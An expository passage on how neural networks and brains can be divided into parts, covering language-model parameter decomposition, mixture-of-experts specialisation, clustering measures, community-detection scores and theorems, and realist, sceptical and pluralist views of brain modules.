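Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters, very small by current standards. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which the method used 9,972. At each position in a text, the model needed an average of 205, or about 2 percent of those used. Many subcomponents had a recognisable role. For example, one responded to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or".

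Subcomponents vary in how often they matter. Two that together direct the model's attention to recent words were important at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of positions. Researchers often treat each attention head, a part designed to fetch information from earlier in the text, as a module, but these two subcomponents spread across several heads.

The number of parts was fairly stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count uses a different criterion from the 9,972.) This stability is an advantage over brain parcellation, which usually returns however many parcels the researcher asks for, although the count presumably still depends on how strongly training penalises extra parts.

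The decomposition is far from exact. With only the subcomponents of non-zero importance switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training. In the search for damaging removals, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's (zero when they are identical) was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't desirable, but they acknowledge that the decomposition is not at all robust to the longer search.

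Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. Each subcomponent lies within one weight matrix, so a job that takes several steps needs a group of them. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method for finding such groups but rarely used it.

### Experts chosen for each token

Mixture-of-experts models are designed to have parts with fixed weights that are used only some of the time. Some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. We know exactly which weights belong to each expert and when it runs, but nobody assigns it a function. The router and experts learn together from the same training on text.

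*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about what experts specialise in. Some studies find experts for broad subjects, such as biology or computer code, while others find that experts respond mainly to particular tokens or to grammar. Both could be partly right, because a subject has its own vocabulary. An expert that handles brackets and semicolons will be active whenever the text is code, even if it does nothing specific to programming.

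The sparsity of the routing also seems to matter. *The Expert Strikes Back* compares neurons inside experts with those in ordinary models by how close each neuron comes to responding to a single recognisable thing. The neurons in experts came closer, and the gap widened as the share of experts used for each token fell.

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reviews growing evidence that experts specialise by function or meaning, starting early in training. The specialisation is stronger when training balances the work among experts over a large, varied batch of text. We would expect this, because balancing within a small batch about one subject would force the router to spread that subject across all the experts.

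The same review cites evidence that a function usually depends jointly on many experts across layers. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks 8 for each token, there are about 4.4 billion possible combinations, so a combination could carry information that no single expert does. According to one study in the review, sparse routing spreads a model's knowledge more widely, which would make any one fact harder to locate.

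The router's choices show when an expert runs, but not which sub-tasks depend on it. According to the review, researchers have identified individual experts whose removal reliably changes a model's behaviour. These experts could also serve other functions, as could the transistors that seemed to be used only for *Donkey Kong*.

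## Whether one division is the correct one

Most studies apply one rule to a system and report the modules it gives. Applying several rules to the same units shows how much the modules depend on the rule. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) did this in *Clustering units in neural networks*, using more than 300 small networks that recognised handwritten digits.

### One network, two sets of modules

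Lange and colleagues treated a module as a cluster of units with similar functions, so they first had to decide what makes two units similar. An upstream measure compares how the units respond to inputs, and a downstream measure compares how they affect outputs. They used two of each:

- **Covariance (upstream).** How strongly two units' activities vary together across images, ignoring whether they move in the same or opposite directions.
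- **Input sensitivity (upstream).** Whether small changes to the same pixels change both units.
- **Output sensitivity (downstream).** Whether small changes to the two units change the same digit outputs.
- **Loss curvature (downstream).** How much the effect of one unit on the network's error depends on the activity of the other.

Each measure had a raw and a rescaled version, making eight in total. For each version, Lange and colleagues used the similarities between units in a layer as link strengths and searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score.

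We can try two of the rescaled measures on the three-unit system. Suppose sub-task P's output is the product of the activities of units 1 and 2, and sub-task Q's output is the product of the activities of units 2 and 3.

| Pair of units | Covariance (upstream) | Output sensitivity (downstream) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Units 1 and 3 are the most similar pair upstream. They are never on together, but the measure ignores sign, and their opposition is stronger than either unit's relation to unit 2. Downstream they share no effects, because unit 1 affects only P and unit 3 affects only Q. With two groups, the upstream measure therefore puts units 1 and 3 together, while the downstream measure separates them.

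In the digit networks, too, measures from the same family usually gave similar clusters, while upstream and downstream measures gave consistently different ones. This was also true of wider and deeper networks. Because a layer can have several different groupings with nearly the same score, Lange and colleagues also scored the clusters from one measure on another measure's similarities, and found that the two families still differed.

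Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas the upstream measures came to agree through training. Training also brought the upstream and downstream measures slightly closer to each other. Lange and colleagues think the two groups might align better in larger networks with more structured tasks. It isn't obvious that recognising a single digit has natural sub-tasks.

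They had also predicted that dropout would lower the modularity score by spreading functions over many units. Dropout instead raised the score by making the units in each cluster behave almost identically. This may explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout made networks more clusterable, and it is another reason not to treat a high score as evidence of a division of labour.

### Scoring the agreement between two groupings

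A common score of agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which is easy to work out by hand. We count the pairs of units that share a group in both groupings, then correct for chance:

ARI = (*T* − *E*) / (½(*A* + *B*) − *E*), where *E* = *AB*/*N*

*A* is the number of pairs of units that share a group in the first grouping, *B* is the number that do in the second, and *T* is the number that do in both. *N* is the total number of pairs. *E* is the value of *T* we would expect if we shuffled the units and kept the group sizes. For example, if the first grouping of six units is {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, then *A* is 6 and *N* is 15.

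| Second grouping | *B* | *T* | *E* | Share of pairs treated alike | ARI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b, c}, {d, e, f} | 6 | 6 | 2.4 | 100% | 1 |
| {a, b}, {c, d, e, f} | 7 | 4 | 2.8 | 67% | 0.32 |
| {a, b, d}, {c, e, f} | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 47% | −0.11 |

The last two groupings agree on 47 percent of pairs, slightly less than expected by chance. In a system this small, moving one unit is enough to lower the index from 1 to 0.32.

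The correction depends on what we mean by chance. In *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*, McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019) discuss a similar score, adjusted mutual information. They object to keeping the group sizes fixed, because an algorithm could have returned groups of any size, so they hold one grouping fixed and average over every possible alternative. If we do the same for the share of pairs treated alike, the last two rows become 0.26 and −0.18.

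Later studies have made other comparisons within one network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies the adjusted Rand index to networks that learn from rewards, apparently to compare detected modules with groupings based on correlated activity. It treats the index as less reliable in more densely connected networks, where the correlation groupings are less distinct. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates separate modularity scores for a recurrent network's structure and function. The clearest disagreement is in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, which had no modules when divided by unit but fairly clear ones when divided by subspace, although 30 percent of their units looked specialised for one task. It is uncertain whether large networks would show the same disagreements.

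### When the labels are not the answer

If two groupings disagree, we would like to check them against the correct one. In an artificial test network, researchers choose the communities first and then add the links, so they know the answer. For real networks they often use outside labels instead, such as people's professions or the known functions of genes. In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argue that it is a mistake to treat these labels as the correct grouping.

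Peel and colleagues use the example of a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions. Researchers often judge an algorithm for dividing networks by whether it recovers the factions from records of who socialised with whom. Peel and colleagues scored many two-way divisions of the club with a stochastic block model, which groups members by their chances of having links to each group. Two very different kinds of division scored well. One followed the factions, and the other, which scored higher, separated leaders from followers. The division into factions scored higher under a version of the model that allows for some members having more links than others.

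If the only surviving record had been a list of the club's officers, people would probably have accepted the division into leaders and followers as the correct one. The three-unit system can also be divided by role. If we link units that are on together, units 1 and 3 are each linked only to unit 2, so a block model could group them even though they are never on together.

Peel and colleagues give four reasons why communities might not match the labels. The labels may be irrelevant to the network's structure, they may reflect a different aspect of it, the network may have no communities, or the algorithm may have failed. Most researchers assume that the algorithm failed. Any of the four could explain why Golechha and colleagues found no specialised clusters in their language models.

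A match doesn't prove that the labels are correct either, because several sets of labels can fit. Peel and colleagues tested five kinds of label for the lawyers in one firm against separate networks of friendship, shared work and advice. In the simplest version of their test, four of the five were significantly related to at least one of the networks. In brain maps, too, cell layers and task responses can support different borders.

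### There is no free lunch, but some groupings are still wrong

Peel and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, by which all methods for finding communities are equally accurate when averaged over every possible problem. For example, three units can be linked in eight ways and grouped in five. In the theorem, each pairing of a network with a "correct" grouping is one problem, so there are 40 problems. An algorithm gives one answer per network, and that answer is correct in one of the five problems with that network. Every algorithm therefore solves 8 of the 40, even one that ignores the links and always puts all the units in one group.

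If the score gives partial credit, the theorem also requires that the score not favour some answers in advance. The share of pairs treated alike is unsuitable because, in this example, always answering "three separate units" would average 0.6, while always answering "one group" would average 0.4. Peel and colleagues used adjusted mutual information, but McCarthy and colleagues found that it still has a tiny bias towards these two extreme answers.

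Some methods may still be better than others for real networks, although people sometimes take the theorem to rule this out. In *No free lunch in community detection?*, Peixoto (2021) argues that averaging over every pairing amounts to drawing the network and the correct grouping independently at random. For 100 units, a typical problem is a random network with 72 groups unrelated to its links, and no algorithm could recover them. Real brains and trained networks don't arise this way, because evolution, development and learning shape their connections. Peel and colleagues also accept that one method may be best for a restricted class of problems.

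Peixoto's alternative test is whether a grouping lets us describe the network more briefly. For example, two cliques of ten units with one link between them contain 190 pairs of units, so listing whether each pair is linked takes 190 bits. If we first group the units by clique, we need only about 40 bits: 20 to say which group each unit is in, 13 to say how many links fall within and between the groups, and 7 to say which pair of units links the two groups. If each group instead contained half of each clique, the same method would take about 215 bits, which is more than listing the pairs without any grouping.

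In *Implicit models, latent compression, intrinsic biases, and cheap lunches in community detection*, Peixoto and Kirkley (2022) used description length to compare methods on more than 500 real networks. A flexible block model that allows groups within groups gave the shortest description for the vast majority, and where a more specialized method gave a shorter one, the difference was small. They also showed that maximizing modularity implicitly assumes groups of equal size and density, which helps explain why it can find communities in random networks.

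Compression can therefore rule out many groupings, but a grouping that gives a short description of the wiring may not separate the sub-tasks. Béna and Goodman's networks had two obvious groups by design, but those groups often specialised only weakly.

### Realism and mutual manipulability

Realists hold that some divisions are correct because they follow real differences in how parts interact and what controls what. Near-decomposability describes one such difference. In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed another test, mutual manipulability. A part of a system is a component of the mechanism for a task if changing the part can change how the system performs the task, and changing whether or how the system performs the task can change the part.

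Units 1 and 2 pass both halves of this test for P, since silencing either one stops P and starting P turns both on. Unit 3 fails both halves, so P's components are units 1 and 2. By the same reasoning, Q's are units 2 and 3. Unlike the modularity score, the test allows unit 2 to belong to both P and Q. It also requires more than correlation, because a unit that becomes active whenever P runs but isn't needed for P would fail the first half.

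The test has trouble excluding background conditions. Local blood flow seems to pass both halves, because cutting it off stops a task and starting the task increases it (functional MRI relies on this increase). We could exclude anything whose loss impairs nearly every task, but we would have to decide how many tasks are too many, and some general-purpose brain regions might be excluded too. Other philosophers object that nobody can change a whole task without also changing its parts, so the second half of the test isn't really a separate experiment.

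A larger problem for realists is that researchers must choose a task before they can apply the test. If the task is "do either P or Q", all three units are components of one mechanism. Mutual manipulability can be used to identify the components involved in a chosen task, but not to decide which tasks to choose. Craver himself has argued that where one mechanism ends and another begins depends partly on researchers' interests.

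Realists can answer that the choice of task would matter less if many different tasks and methods led to the same borders. Some evidence suggests that they do, such as the cerebellar maps that predicted responses to tasks they were not based on. Lange and colleagues' results are evidence against this, at least in small networks.

### Whether the brain has stable parts

Sceptics think brain function is too distributed for any division into stable parts to be correct. In his 2022 book *The Entangled Brain*, Pessoa goes further than his earlier argument for networks and holds that functions arise from interactions among widely distributed, overlapping circuits.

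In *Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions*, Westlin, Theriault and colleagues (2023) challenge three assumptions they find in most studies: that a kind of mental event has its own set of neurons, that this set is the same across people and situations, and that researchers can study it apart from the rest of the brain and the body.

Westlin and colleagues argue against the first by citing a study in which people distinguished letters from numbers. About 20 percent of voxels showed a significant increase in signal after 25 trials, and about 72 percent did after 500. An analysis that did not assume a fixed response shape raised the 72 percent to about 96 percent. Westlin and colleagues conclude that the small "islands" in most published scans may come from too little data and strict thresholds.

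The widespread signal is weaker evidence against modules than it sounds. With twenty times as many trials, the standard error is about 4.5 times smaller, and much weaker responses become statistically significant. A region can be highly selective even if most of the brain responds a little. The face area is the standard example, and the language patch in area 45 is another. Their selectivity is a difference in the size of the response, so more trials wouldn't make it disappear. Some of the widespread signal might also come from alertness or breathing, and Westlin and colleagues leave open whether all of it supports the behaviour.

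Their evidence that a region's job can change is harder for realists to answer. After sighted people wore blindfolds for a long period, their visual cortex became more active when they touched things. Disrupting it with magnetic pulses then made them worse at distinguishing Braille characters, but did not impair people who had not worn blindfolds. A realist could say that the visual cortex has one general working that can serve touch as well as sight, but would have to specify what that working is.

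Westlin and colleagues also argue that different sets of neurons can produce the same mental event. A patient without a working amygdala, a structure many researchers connect with fear, can still feel and recognise fear under some conditions. When identical twins had both lost almost all of the amygdala, only one had trouble with fear. These cases conflict with the assumption that everyone uses the same part for the same job, but they don't show that the brain has no parts, since it could have a spare part that does the same job.

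Sceptics also have to explain why damage can be selective. If every region contributed equally to every function, injuries of the same size should cause much the same problems wherever they occur. Westlin and colleagues say that the whole brain can be involved in a function without every area being able to do the same work. But if regions contribute unequally, a realist can ask why a map of the largest differences shouldn't count as a division into parts. Westlin and colleagues accept that studies designed to detect whole-brain activity could still find localised functions, so data could settle part of their disagreement with realists.

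### Different divisions for different questions

Pluralists think that several divisions can be correct, because researchers divide systems for different purposes. A surgeon wants to know what a patient will lose if a piece of tissue is removed, so grouping parts by their downstream effects is more useful. Someone studying how a network represents images has more reason to group units by their inputs. Peel and colleagues take a similar view of network communities, saying that there is no universally accepted definition of a community "nor should there be."

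Pluralists have to explain why some groupings are unacceptable. We could group neurons by the order in which an experimenter recorded them, for example, and someone might have a use for the list. Pluralists can reply that a grouping's purpose determines which test it must pass, but not whether it passes. A grouping meant to describe the wiring should shorten the description. One meant to show what a task needs should predict the effects of new damage, and one meant to show which points respond alike should also do so on new tasks. Grouping by recording order would normally fail all three tests.

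This reply brings pluralism close to realism, since facts about the system then make each answer to a question right or wrong. The remaining dispute is whether the answers to different questions will converge as the evidence improves. Those answers can't converge in the three-unit system, because we already have all the evidence. The pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} correctly show which units each sub-task needs, and the division into {1, 3} and {2} correctly separates the specialised units from the shared one.
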